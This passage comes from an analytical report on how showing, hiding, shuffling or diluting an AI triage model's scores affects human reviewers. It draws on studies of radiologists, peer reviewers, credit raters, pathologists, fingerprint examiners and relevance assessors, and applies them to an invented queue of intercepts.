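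This influence was mostly on less serious findings. For flagged findings that didn't need immediate care, 76% of answers in the immediate group were "present", against 65% in the judge-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest radiologists put more effort into critical findings. They made this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation, but it gives some reason to expect less anchoring when analysts know the stakes are high.

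#### Right and wrong flags

Fogliato and colleagues checked whether the influence helped or hurt by looking at the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, because the correct answers were most reliable for those findings.

| Findings with the most reliable answers | AI shown at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
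| False alarms when the AI was wrong | 41% | 36% |
| Missed findings when the AI was wrong | 27% | 25% |
| Missed findings when the AI was right | 11% | 8% |

As expected, judging first raised accuracy by 4 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 points where the AI was right. On those figures, it raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The AI in the study was wrong on about 6% of all findings, and at that rate judging first would lower overall accuracy by about 1.6 points.

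Fogliato and colleagues write that radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start did better whenever it was right, but their table shows an exception, as these radiologists missed more of the findings that were present (11%, against 8%). The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in a study of 19 people, so neither the trade-off nor the exception is well established.

Across all findings, accuracy was 91% when radiologists saw the AI's output immediately and 90% when they judged first. These figures are of little use for choosing between the two designs, because marking every finding absent would have scored 93%. The miss rates are more relevant to triage, and they hardly differ. Radiologists missed 16% of the findings that were present when they saw the output immediately and 17% when they judged first.

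Experiments with laypeople are also inconclusive. Fogliato and colleagues write that predicting first had a marginal benefit in a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen. In an earlier study with a similar setup, Fogliato and two other colleagues detected no difference in performance between the two orders.

#### Second opinions and usefulness

The radiologists could also mark any finding on which they would want a colleague's opinion. Both groups marked about 1% of findings, but on different kinds of findings. When a radiologist saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, the immediate group marked it 11% of the time and the judge-first group 6%. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, the judge-first group marked it more often, 3% of the time compared with 1% in the immediate group.

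Fogliato and colleagues interpret this as a sign that radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start weighed it more carefully. The judge-first radiologists may instead have noticed the disagreement only after filling in the form, and not gone back to it. Several participants never requested a second opinion, so a few individuals may have driven the result. Whatever the explanation, an agency shouldn't rely on the analyst to report a conflict between her first verdict and the score, because the software has both and can refer the item automatically.

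Radiologists in the judge-first group found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the immediate group (p = .11). The gap was under 10 percentage points for the first five images and as much as 30 for the last five. The judge-first group may have found the AI less useful because its output came too late to help with the reading. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first didn't measurably slow the work, but times varied so much between radiologists that the study could easily have missed a moderate delay.

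### Do people cling to their first answer?

After seeing the AI's output, the judge-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Even where they disagreed with the AI, they revised their answers about 5% of the time. This fits the main objection to judge-first designs, that people tend to defend an answer once they have committed to it. If so, the design would replace anchoring on the machine's score with anchoring on the analyst's own first impression.

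A low revision rate alone doesn't prove the objection. Only about half of the AI's flags were correct, and a flag that an expert has just failed to support is probably less reliable than average. To test whether people cling to their first answers, researchers need to know what the same people would have concluded without giving one.

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues made that comparison in a randomized trial, reported in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*. They asked 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, to review a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. For half of the reviewers, the graph was frozen on its first frame, which showed almost no improvement over the baseline. After they submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise. The other half saw the working graph from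 the start. If reviewers cling to their first scores, the first group's revised scores should be lower than the second group's scores.

After revision, the scores from reviewers who first saw the frozen graph did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen the working graph all along (p = .61 for both measures). Their average rating for the quality of the paper's evidence, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 1.91 to 2.39, compared with 2.35 in the other group. Their average overall score, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 5.52 to 5.91, compared with 6.04.

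The trial does not rule out a moderate effect. Liu and colleagues express each gap as the chance that a randomly chosen score from the comparison group is higher than one from the other group, where 50% means no difference. For the evidence rating, this chance was 64% before revision and 49% after it, with a confidence interval from 38% to 59%. At the upper end, more than half of the original gap would remain. Among the least confident reviewers, revised overall scores tended to be lower than the comparison group's, but each group had only 13 such reviewers.

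The trial also made revision unusually easy. The reviewers learned that the page was misleading, so they could change their scores without admitting a mistake, and they could check the new graph themselves. An analyst who sees a high score after dismissing an intercept learns only that a model rated it higher than she did. As far as she knows, she read the text correctly, and she can't tell from the score what she missed.

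Research on credit ratings comes closer to that situation. In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues ran six three-session studies in which people rated companies' creditworthiness. According to *The Confidence Equation*, a Journal of Management Studies summary of the research, participants gave a first estimate, received the AI's advice, chose whether to adjust and later learned how accurate both had been.

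Here, participants' final ratings did lean toward their first estimates. When the AI's estimate was far from their own, they were more likely to revise but covered a smaller share of the distance. Staying close to their first estimates made them less accurate, since the AI outperformed them and those who moved further toward it made smaller errors. Full-time employees behaved in broadly the same way. The tendency was slightly stronger when the advice came from a human, so distrust of machines can't fully explain it.

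In some sessions, participants also saw the company's credit score from the previous year. They followed the AI more readily when the old score was close to its advice, and relied on their own judgment when the two conflicted. An analyst who sees a model's score next to another cue, such as a watchlist entry, might do the same. If so, the effect of revealing the score would depend on what else appears with it.

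In the credit-rating studies, participants' first estimates moved closer to the AI's over the three sessions. Accuracy also improved, so much of this was probably useful learning. But a reviewer who sees the score after every item can learn to predict the scores, including the wrong ones. Her first verdicts then become less independent of the model, even though she still judges each item before seeing its score. An agency that uses first verdicts to check the model would need some reviewers who rarely or never see its scores.

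#### Why the results differ

The radiologists almost never changed their answers, the credit raters changed theirs too little, and many of the laypeople judging criminal cases changed theirs when they shouldn't have. Expertise may explain part of the difference, since specialists have better grounds for trusting their first judgment.

Differences between the forms may explain some of the rest. The radiologists had answered 33 questions per image and could keep every answer by moving on. Agudo and colleagues' judge-first participants had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, so their own earlier answer was no longer the default. Nobody has varied the form while keeping the task and the people the same, and an agency could run that experiment inexpensively.

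### How far should a reviewer move?

We need a standard for how much revision is right before we can say that somebody clings to a first answer or gives way too easily. In a simple model, the final estimate is a weighted average of the first estimate and the advice, and the advice's share is called the weight of advice.

If neither source is biased and their errors are independent, the most accurate blend depends on how widely each source's errors spread. With σ for the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their typical size, the best weight is:

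$$w^{*} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{analyst}}^{2}}{\sigma_{\text{analyst}}^{2} + \sigma_{\text{model}}^{2}}$$

Take an invented analyst whose estimates have a typical error of 20 percentage points, and pair her with either of two models:

| Weight on the model | Typical final error, equally accurate model (20 points) | Typical final error, more accurate model (10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
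| 0.3 | 15.2 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 14.1 (best) | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 16.5 | 8.9 (best) |
| 1 (adopts it) | 20.0 | 10.0 |

When the analyst and the model are equally accurate, an analyst who moves only 30% of the way toward the model's estimate does nearly as well as one who moves halfway, and both beat the model. With the more accurate model, moving 30% of the way leaves her with a worse estimate than if she had adopted the model's. The credit raters were in a similar position, because their AI was better than they were.

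Blending an analyst's estimate with the model's score helps because their errors partly cancel out. A first estimate that leans toward the score repeats some of the model's errors, so blending corrects less. This is the best theoretical argument for judging first. But an analyst and a triage model usually work from the same text and may be misled by the same phrase, so the real gain will be smaller than the table suggests.

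In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. On average, the experts ended up about halfway between their earlier estimate and the AI's, giving the AI's estimate a mean weight of 0.51. The mean weight was 0.54 with a 10-second countdown and 0.48 without one (p = .017). More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

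That is more than people usually move, and it suggests that having already judged a case offers little protection from the influence of an AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people move about 30% of the way toward outside advice on average, though a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an algorithm found that they moved about 54% of the way.

But the experiment didn't test a screen that asks for a judgment before showing the AI's estimate. In the second round, the experts saw the estimate immediately. Two weeks had passed since the first round, so few would have remembered their first answers well enough to feel committed to them.

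The size of the shift is uncertain as well. Estimates of tumor cells vary from one occasion to the next, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the movement may have nothing to do with it. The formula makes this worse because it ignores the direction of movement:

$$\text{normalized weight} = \frac{|\text{final}-\text{first}|}{|\text{final}-\text{advice}| + |\text{final}-\text{first}|}$$

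Suppose an expert's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%. Two weeks later she ignores the AI and happens to say 30%. The usual weight of advice is −0.5, which shows that she moved away from the AI's estimate. The normalized weight is 0.25, as though she had moved a quarter of the way toward it. Greater scatter under a countdown could therefore explain some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54.

Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression that takes direction into account, in which the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The regression doesn't fully solve the problem, because the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate both depend on how many tumor cells are really there, so they would tend to agree even if the AI's estimate were hidden.

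The effect on accuracy depends on the measure. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, although practice may have contributed because the AI round always came second. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts followed the AI to the other side of the threshold, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct answer in 38.

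So the AI improved the estimates on average, but the switches it prompted at the threshold did slightly more harm than good. An agency that logs first and final verdicts could likewise count the wrong verdicts corrected and the correct ones overturned, once it learns which items were relevant. The counts would show whether revealing the score helps analysts with their decision, which is usually whether to escalate an item.

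### Versions in forensic laboratories and cancer screening

Forensic science has a related procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and Kukucka have extended beyond comparisons of two marks. A fingerprint examiner who follows it records what she sees in the crime-scene print before she looks at the suspect's print. The laboratory also records any changes she makes later, so a supervisor can check whether she noticed a feature only after the suspect's print suggested where to look.

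The procedure protects an examiner's reading of the evidence from the influence of the item she will compare it with. A judge-first triage screen would protect an analyst's reading from the influence of a model's score, but revisions should be treated differently there. A feature that an examiner finds only after seeing the suspect's print deserves suspicion, whereas an analyst may be right to change her verdict after seeing an accurate model's score.

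In the German mammography study PRAIM (2025), the software included a "safety net" that alerted a radiologist to a suspicious scan only after she had called it normal. The alert interrupts her only when she and the model disagree, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to reopen every image. It targets missed cancers and does nothing about harmless scans she wrongly considers suspicious. Cancers found after an alert are a gain over reading without AI, but they don't show that the order mattered, because a warning from the start might have revealed the same cancers.

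The equivalent in a triage queue would be an alert whenever an analyst dismisses an intercept that the model ranked highly. Suppose the software did this for the top 50 in the invented batch, and she correctly dismissed the 40 irrelevant intercepts but also dismissed 2 of the 10 relevant ones. She would receive 42 alerts, 40 of them wrong. She might soon learn to click past them, and the 10 relevant intercepts below rank 50 would never trigger one.

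## Does shuffling the order help?

A judge-first screen hides an item's score, but its position in a list sorted by score still hints at it. Shuffling the list removes that clue, but an analyst who stops early may then miss the most promising items. How much this risk matters depends on what the software shuffles.

### The pool, the shortlist or the band

The software could shuffle all 1,000 intercepts in the invented batch, so that the 100 the analyst has time for are a random sample. It could instead shortlist the model's top 100 and shuffle only those. Or it could divide the shortlist into bands, say ranks 1–50 and 51–100, shuffle each band separately and show the higher band first.

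| Relevant intercepts found (averages for shuffled queues) | After 50 read | After 75 read | After 100 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by score | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Whole pool shuffled | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Top 100 shuffled | 7 | 10.5 | 14 |
| Two bands of 50, each shuffled | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Shuffling the whole pool removes the benefit of the ranking. This would do no harm only if she read all 1,000 intercepts, which would take 50 hours.

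If the analyst finishes the shortlist, she finds 14 relevant intercepts whether or not it is shuffled. If someone calls her away after 50, she has found 7 on average in a shuffled list instead of 10 in a sorted one, and chance could easily make that 5 or 9. An analyst who lingers over the first 50 intercepts and never opens the last 17 misses about 1.4 relevant ones in the sorted queue and about 2.4 in a shuffled one. Shuffling gives her less reason to linger over the first 50, but any time she does lose there makes her miss more relevant intercepts.

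Bands preserve most of the ranking's value. After 50 intercepts, she has read the whole upper band and found all 10 of its relevant items. If she stops partway through a band, though, she could miss some of its strongest items, which a sorted list might have put first.

However, bands also preserve some of the bias. She can't distinguish rank 4 from rank 44, but she can tell that both rank above 96. If she knows how the queue works, she can tell from whether an intercept appears in the first or second half of her session whether it comes from a group in which one in five is relevant or one in twelve. Wider bands reveal less about the score, but they cause her to miss more relevant intercepts when she stops early.

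### Order without a ranking

The evidence on shuffling is less direct, because Dror and Wertheim never gave fingerprint examiners a shuffled list with the scores hidden. The largest trial of reading order was in breast cancer screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, analyzed results for 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centers.

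The readers worked through batches with a median of 35 women. For each batch, software randomly decided whether the two readers would see the women in the same order or in opposite orders. The researchers expected attention to fade during a batch. With opposite orders, the women one reader saw last were the ones the other saw first.

The change made no detectable difference. The readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 fewer to 4 more cancers per 10,000 women, which excludes the gain of 5 per 10,000 that the researchers designed the trial to detect. Rates of recall for further tests and of disagreement between readers were also almost the same.

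This result is weak evidence about rank anchoring. Each batch contained all the women screened on one machine in one day, so a woman's position in the batch was unrelated to a model's score. The software also reversed the order instead of shuffling it. The trial tested a remedy for reader fatigue, but the readers didn't need one, because the first reader's cancer detection was about the same at the 40th case as at the first.

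A more relevant exploratory finding from the trial is that first readers recalled 6.4% of women at the start of a batch but only 4.6% at the 40th case. They seem to have become stricter about calling a scan suspicious as they worked, with no measurable drop in cancers detected. The odds of recall fell by 17% over 40 cases, or by 11% after Taylor-Phillips and colleagues adjusted for age and previous screening, so differences between the women explain part of the drop. The time of each woman's appointment probably doesn't explain the rest, because the first reader worked through about half the batches in reverse.

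In a sorted triage queue, a similar drift would coincide with the ranking. An analyst who escalates more readily at the start of a session would escalate high-ranked intercepts more often even if she ignored the model, and her log would look like evidence of rank anchoring. Shuffling would spread the drift evenly across high and low scores.

But shuffling wouldn't keep her standard steady. A harmless intercept would still be more likely to cause a false alarm at the start of the session than at the end, though the error would no longer follow the model's ranking. That helps when the model has misplaced an item, because a relevant intercept with a low score is no longer also left until the analyst is strictest. A random order also lets an agency measure the drift by comparing similar items that happened to appear early and late.

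### Alternating the results of a search

Research on voters tests more directly whether changing the order reduces its influence. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with a total of 3,600 people in 39 countries. Participants read short biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election, and said how they would vote. They then used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes and answered again.

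Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages, half favoring each candidate. One group saw the most pro-Cameron pages first, another saw the most pro-Miliband pages first, and a third saw pages alternating between the two candidates. With one-sided rankings, votes for the favored candidate rose by 39.0%. A banner warning that the ranking was biased reduced the rise to 22.1%, and adding a label beside each result reduced it to 13.8%. People who saw the warnings also clicked more on results lower in the list and spent more time on them.

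Epstein and colleagues report that only the alternating order eliminated the effect. Among people who received no warning, those who noticed the bias shifted more toward the favored candidate than those who didn't. This agrees with the earlier finding that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

However, the comparison overstates the benefit of alternating the order. An alternating list favors neither candidate, so it doesn't consistently push voters toward either one. It also isn't a shuffle, because the strongest pages for each candidate still came first. Participants who saw this list may have relied on the top results as heavily as the others did, but the effects canceled out because each candidate held about half of the top places.

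Order effects don't cancel out in a triage queue, because the analyst has to reach a correct verdict on each intercept, and a careful reading of the first one doesn't make up for a careless reading of the last. So the experiments show that order can strongly influence people and that warnings only partly help, but not that shuffling improves individual verdicts.

### When two independent orderings beat one

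A mathematical model helps explain why an analyst's independence from the ranking could matter. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, consider a set of items of which one is the best. An algorithm shows a person its top few items, and the person picks one without seeing the rest. Both have an imperfect ordering of the items in mind. In the version that the researchers analyze most fully, an ordering becomes less likely with every pair of items it puts the wrong way round:

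$$P(\text{ordering}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-\varphi d}$$

Here d is the number of wrongly ordered pairs, φ measures accuracy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Donahue and colleagues prove that a person who chooses from an algorithm's top two items is more likely to pick the best item than either would be alone, if the two are equally accurate and their orderings are independent. They also prove that if the person is fully anchored, so that they treat the algorithm's ordering as the truth and make errors around it, the pair does worse than the algorithm alone whenever the person has a choice to make. This holds no matter how accurate either one is.

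#### A queue of three intercepts

Suppose intercept A is the most important, followed by B and then C, and each wrongly ordered pair halves the probability of an ordering. The six possible orderings then have these chances out of 21:

| Ordering | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances out of 21 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The model and the analyst each put A first in 12 of 21 cases, so either alone would pick it 57.1% of the time.

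Now the software shows the analyst the model's top two in random order. These are A and B in 12 cases out of 21, and A and C in 6. In the other 3 cases, the model has dropped A and she can't recover it. Her own ordering puts A above B in 14 cases out of 21 and A above C in 16. Her chance of picking A is:

$$\frac{12}{21}\times\frac{14}{21} + \frac{6}{21}\times\frac{16}{21} = 59.9\%$$

The gain of nearly 3 points comes about because she and the model can correct each other. Sometimes the model ranks A second and she prefers it to the model's first choice. At other times she would have picked the wrong intercept, but the model has already removed it.

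If she instead sees the two intercepts in the model's order and takes that order as the truth, she keeps the model's first choice in 14 cases out of 21 and switches to its second in 7. Her chance of picking A falls to:

$$\frac{12}{21}\times\frac{14}{21} + \frac{6}{21}\times\frac{7}{21} = 47.6\%$$

For partial anchoring, Donahue and colleagues replace d with a weighted average of the pairs that differ from the true order and the pairs that differ from the algorithm's order. With their formula, the example gives:

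| Weight on the model's order | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 59.9% |
| 0.25 | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% |
| 1 (fully anchored) | 47.6% |
| Model or analyst alone | 57.1% |

Even a weight of 0.25 erases the benefit in this small case. In the researchers' simulations with five items, working together could still help when anchoring was weak or the algorithm showed few items.

#### What the model takes for granted

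The large loss under full anchoring depends on the assumption that an anchored analyst believes the algorithm's order but departs from it at random, which adds errors without adding knowledge. An analyst who always took the first item would match the model's 57.1%. Only an experiment could show whether real analysts copy a ranking faithfully or follow it with errors of their own.

Shuffling also can't guarantee that the analyst's judgment is independent of the triage model's, because a phrase that misleads both will do so wherever the intercept appears in the list.

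The assumption of equal accuracy matters even more. If the model improves so that each wrongly ordered pair cuts an ordering's probability to a quarter instead of a half, the model alone would put A first 76.2% of the time. The same analyst, choosing independently between its top two, would pick A 65.3% of the time, which is better than she could do alone but much worse than accepting the model's first choice. For three items with two shown, Donahue and colleagues find that the pair can beat a more accurate algorithm only if the algorithm's lead is very small. They find that the pair can benefit across a larger accuracy gap when the person is the more accurate of the two.

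So shuffling could do harm when the model is much better than the analyst and she never sees its ranking. Showing her the ranking after she records her own judgment would let her combine the two, but the theorems don't cover this. They also concern picking a single best item, whereas an analyst may escalate several intercepts or none.

### What a shuffled list asks of the reviewer

The Dutch national police are considering hiding scores and shuffling candidate lists in fingerprint searches, but had not done so when Gibb and Riemen described the police's system. The candidate list still showed the score, and Gibb and Riemen wanted more research on how the change would affect examiners and operations.

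They worry that if 95% of hits are at rank 1, examiners may learn to pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. With a system that accurate, examiners might also resist shuffling, because they would need more comparisons to find the match. Suppose a list of 20 candidates contains a match, and the other 5% of matches are spread evenly over ranks 2 to 20. An examiner who stops at the match needs 1.5 comparisons on average if the list is sorted and 10.5 if it is shuffled. Shuffling adds no comparisons in a laboratory that requires examiners to compare every candidate, but such a laboratory already has a rule against skipping.

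In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka propose the same combination of hidden scores and random order for face searches. They also suggest showing candidates one at a time, an idea from research on eyewitness lineups. This is meant to discourage people from picking whichever face looks most like the person in the photograph. In a triage queue, showing one intercept at a time would also stop an analyst from scanning ahead for the easy cases.

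None of this helps if the reviewer can't make the judgment unaided. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists in random order. Commercial software searched more than a million Australian passport images for faces resembling an applicant, and 36 students then looked for the applicant among eight candidates. The applicant was in half of the lists.

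The students answered correctly for 45.1% of adult applicants, 41.1% of adolescents and 39.0% of children. Someone who said "not present" every time would have scored 50%. In a second experiment, 24 passport officers who review such lists at work did no better than untrained people, while seven specialist examiners scored 20 percentage points higher.

White and colleagues had no group with a ranked list, so their results don't show whether the random order helped or hurt. But they found that people can make many errors even without a visible ranking to mislead them. An agency that shuffles a queue relies on its analysts' own judgment, so it should first find out how good that judgment is.

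The length of the list also matters. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition*, varied the number of candidates shown to inexperienced and experienced facial reviewers. With lists of 100 images, both groups found fewer matches, made more false identifications, felt less confident and took longer. Response times suggested that reviewers who found the right face did so quickly, while those who couldn't find it turned to error-prone guessing.

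These experiments varied length, so they don't show that shuffling makes a long list worse. But a reviewer with a sorted list can concentrate on the top and skim the rest, with some justification if the ranking is accurate. In a shuffled list, any item might be the one the model ranked first, so she has to examine them all carefully. Length may matter less for intercepts, because an analyst can judge each one separately, whereas a face reviewer has to find a single match among many similar candidates.

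An agency that wants to shuffle should therefore start with a list its analysts can reliably finish. In the invented batch, a shuffled top 50 takes 150 minutes to read and contains 10 relevant intercepts. Extending the shuffle to the top 100 adds 4 relevant intercepts but uses the full 300 minutes. If the analyst then loses an hour to a meeting, she leaves 20 intercepts unread and misses 2.8 relevant ones on average. With two shuffled bands, she would miss an average of 1.6.

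## Does mixing in unranked items help?

Reviewers can still tell that the model chose every item on a shuffled shortlist. Mixing in other items without marking them weakens that cue. The software can add items from the bottom of the ranking, which makes relevant items rarer in the queue, or items already known to be relevant, which makes them more common. The prevalence of relevant items seems to affect people's judgment, but experiments with documents and with pictures suggest opposite effects.

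### What presence in the queue reveals

In the invented batch, 14 of the model's top 100 intercepts are relevant. Suppose the software replaces the lowest-ranked 10 of these with 10 drawn at random from the bottom 900. On average, this removes 0.8 relevant intercepts and adds 0.07, leaving about 13.3. Replacing the lowest-ranked 50 in the same way removes 4 and adds 0.3, leaving about 10.3.

| Intercepts replaced, out of 100 | Relevant intercepts in the queue | Odds of relevance, compared with the whole batch |
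|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 8.0 times as high |
| 10 | 13.3 | 7.5 times as high |
| 20 | 12.5 | 7.0 times as high |
| 50 | 10.3 | 5.6 times as high |

The last column shows how much an analyst can infer from an intercept's presence in the queue alone. Replacing 10 barely changes this, and even when half the queue is replaced, an intercept's presence is still good evidence that it is relevant. If mixing in a few unranked items changed her verdicts a lot, the cause would have to be psychological. She might start to doubt every item, or judge each one differently because of the others she has read.

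The cue also remains if she can spot the additions. Random intercepts from the bottom 900 may be so irrelevant that she dismisses them at a glance and still treats the rest as the model's choices. Intercepts from just below the cutoff, say ranks 101–200, would be harder to spot.

### The same documents in different company

In *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack (2016) tested whether the other documents in a review set affect how people judge a document. In a laboratory study, assessors judged the same documents in sets built by relevance, uncertainty or random sampling. Relevance sampling selects the documents that a model rates most likely to be relevant, much as a triage queue does. Uncertainty sampling selects those the model classifies with the least confidence, and random sampling doesn't use the model.

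Assessors called the documents relevant 54% of the time in the random and uncertainty-sampled sets, but only 42% in the relevance-sampled sets (p < .0002). We would expect the opposite if being selected by a model worked as an endorsement. However, an endorsement can influence only reviewers who know or guess how the queue was built, while the other documents in the set can influence anyone who reads them. Both effects could therefore exist and partly cancel out.

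*On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery* (Roegiest, 2017) reports a user study that used the same three sampling methods and found an effect in the same direction. The time people took to judge a document did not differ substantially between the methods, which suggests that the documents shown alongside it affect people's judgment rather than their effort.

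More "relevant" verdicts may not mean more accurate judgments. The 54% and 42% cover relevant and irrelevant documents together, so the 12-point difference could consist of extra hits, extra false alarms or both. If the rise were 12 points for both the 14 relevant and 86 irrelevant intercepts in the invented queue, the analyst would escalate 1.7 more relevant intercepts and 10.3 more irrelevant ones. An agency that fears missed threats enough might accept about six false alarms for each extra hit, but the analyst's ability to distinguish relevant from irrelevant intercepts would have improved little, if at all.

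In an earlier experiment, *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited*, Smucker and Jethani (2010) gave people tightly controlled search tasks with result lists of different precision (the share of listed documents that are relevant). Roegiest and Cormack summarize the result as people being more willing to call documents relevant in low-precision lists. Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, reports that people recognized a smaller share of the relevant documents in high-precision lists. So at least some of the additional "relevant" verdicts in the low-precision lists were correct. Inattention probably doesn't explain the misses in the high-precision lists, because participants found those lists easier to judge and concentrated more on them.

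That doesn't make a diluted list better overall. Smucker and Jethani also found that human performance was strongly related to precision, and that the change in judging behavior can reduce the benefit of a more precise list. Mixing leaves fewer relevant intercepts in a triage queue, so it helps only if the analyst's more generous judging more than makes up for the loss.

### Comparison with what came before

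One explanation is that people judge each document against the ones they have just read. In 2013, Scholer and colleagues had assessors rate 48 documents on each of three topics, using a four-point scale. According to *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022), Scholer's team made the first 20 documents high, medium or low in relevance and compared the ratings of the other 28. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) reports that assessors who had started with poor documents tended to give the later ones higher scores. Scholer and colleagues concluded that the first documents shape a person's idea of relevance, and that people can recalibrate it as they see more varied ones. If so, a few low-ranked items near the start of a queue might help an analyst set her standard.

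The rating scale may exaggerate this effect. In a 1988 experiment, people rated 15 document descriptions on a seven-point scale and avoided very high or very low scores early on, perhaps to save them for later. Sakai and colleagues think the seven-point scale is probably the main reason. An analyst who only has to decide whether to escalate an intercept has no extreme scores to save.

*The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (Qarout, Checco and Demartini, 2016) reports a small experiment in which groups of 20 crowd workers judged 30 documents on a single topic. In three of the six groups, only 3 of the 30 documents were relevant, and these appeared at the start, at the end or among the others, depending on the group. Precision, here the share of "relevant" verdicts that were correct, was highest when the three relevant documents came first and lowest when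 they came last. Workers who saw them last made few correct "relevant" verdicts and many wrong ones. After 27 irrelevant documents, they seem to have loosened their standard for relevance without getting better at recognizing relevant documents.

When half of the documents were relevant, their order made no significant difference. The result for the unbalanced sets only just met the researchers' corrected significance threshold (p = .007, against .008), and accuracy and recall (the share of relevant documents found) did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence about trained reviewers, because there were three relevant documents per worker and no checks for careless answers. Still, it suggests that a long run of low-ranked items at the start of a queue could do harm, which is a reason to spread them throughout.

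Sakai and colleagues ran a far larger comparison, collecting eight judgments on each of 32,375 pairs of a search topic and a document. Half of the judgments were made with the documents that many search systems had ranked highly placed first, and half with the same documents in random order, which mixed weaker documents among stronger ones from the start. The sorted order tended to make assessors favor the highly ranked documents.

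That looks more like rank anchoring than like comparison with poor documents nearby, since people who hold back their top scores would have underrated the early documents. But agreement between assessors and time per document differed too little to matter in practice. The assessors chose among only three grades of relevance and could go back to change their answers, which may have kept the differences small. Because both orders contained the same documents, the comparison is better evidence for scattering weak items among strong ones than for adding weak items to a queue.

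Rahbariasl describes a 2011 study in which Scholer and colleagues found that assessors tend to give a document the same verdict as the one before it, an effect they called judgment inertia. After a string of low-ranked items, inertia would lead an analyst to dismiss the next relevant intercept, whereas comparison with the weak items would make it stand out. Some of the inertia may not be error, because neighboring documents may have deserved the same verdict. The assessors worked for TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations whose early document lists were sorted by identifier, and Sakai and colleagues note that this order can put relevant documents from the same source next to each other.

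### When relevant items are rare

Research on visual search suggests that adding low-ranked items could do harm. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people who search images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who almost never find anything may give up on each image sooner or demand stronger evidence before saying yes. If the effect holds for a triage queue, replacing 50 intercepts would cause more misses, because relevant ones would fall from 14% of the queue to 10.3%. The companion experiments suggest that the same change would cause fewer misses.

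Some extra caution is rational when targets are rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) repeats a standard example from breast cancer screening. If 1% of women have cancer, and a mammogram flags 80% of those who do and 10% of those who don't, only about 7% of flagged women have cancer. Suppose an analyst's first impression of an intercept is equally reliable. An intercept that seems relevant to her then has a 57% chance of being relevant in the original queue and a 48% chance in the half-replaced one. She would be right to look for slightly more evidence in the second queue, so we should count only a larger shift as bias.

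Documents also differ from images. A searcher can miss a knife in an X-ray because she never looked at that corner of the bag, but an analyst who reads a short intercept to the end has at least seen every word. Stopping early is a bigger risk with long documents, which people skim.

*Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour* (Jethani, 2011), the most direct test with documents, found no clear low-prevalence effect. Participants judged sets in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the documents were relevant. They made the fewest mistakes at 50% and the most at 90%, and the quality of their judgments did not differ significantly between 10% and 50%. Rarity could still reduce accuracy modestly, and the experiment didn't test prevalences of 1% or less, at which many real threats occur.

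The poor result at 90% relevant fits the earlier finding that people judge documents more strictly when they see them among relevant ones. It suggests that adding low-ranked items could help in a legal or medical review where the model is so good that nearly everything in the queue is relevant. A triage queue with 14% relevant items is already close to Jethani's lowest level, and adding low-ranked items reduces that percentage further.

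von Felten and colleagues studied an imbalance in the AI's training data, not in the queue. They asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One version of the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases. With that version, participants were worse at telling when to rely on the advice, and the AI's bias and their own neglect of how common each disease is reinforced each other. With the balanced version, their reliance could improve over time. The researchers also noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence the answers people gave before they saw its advice.

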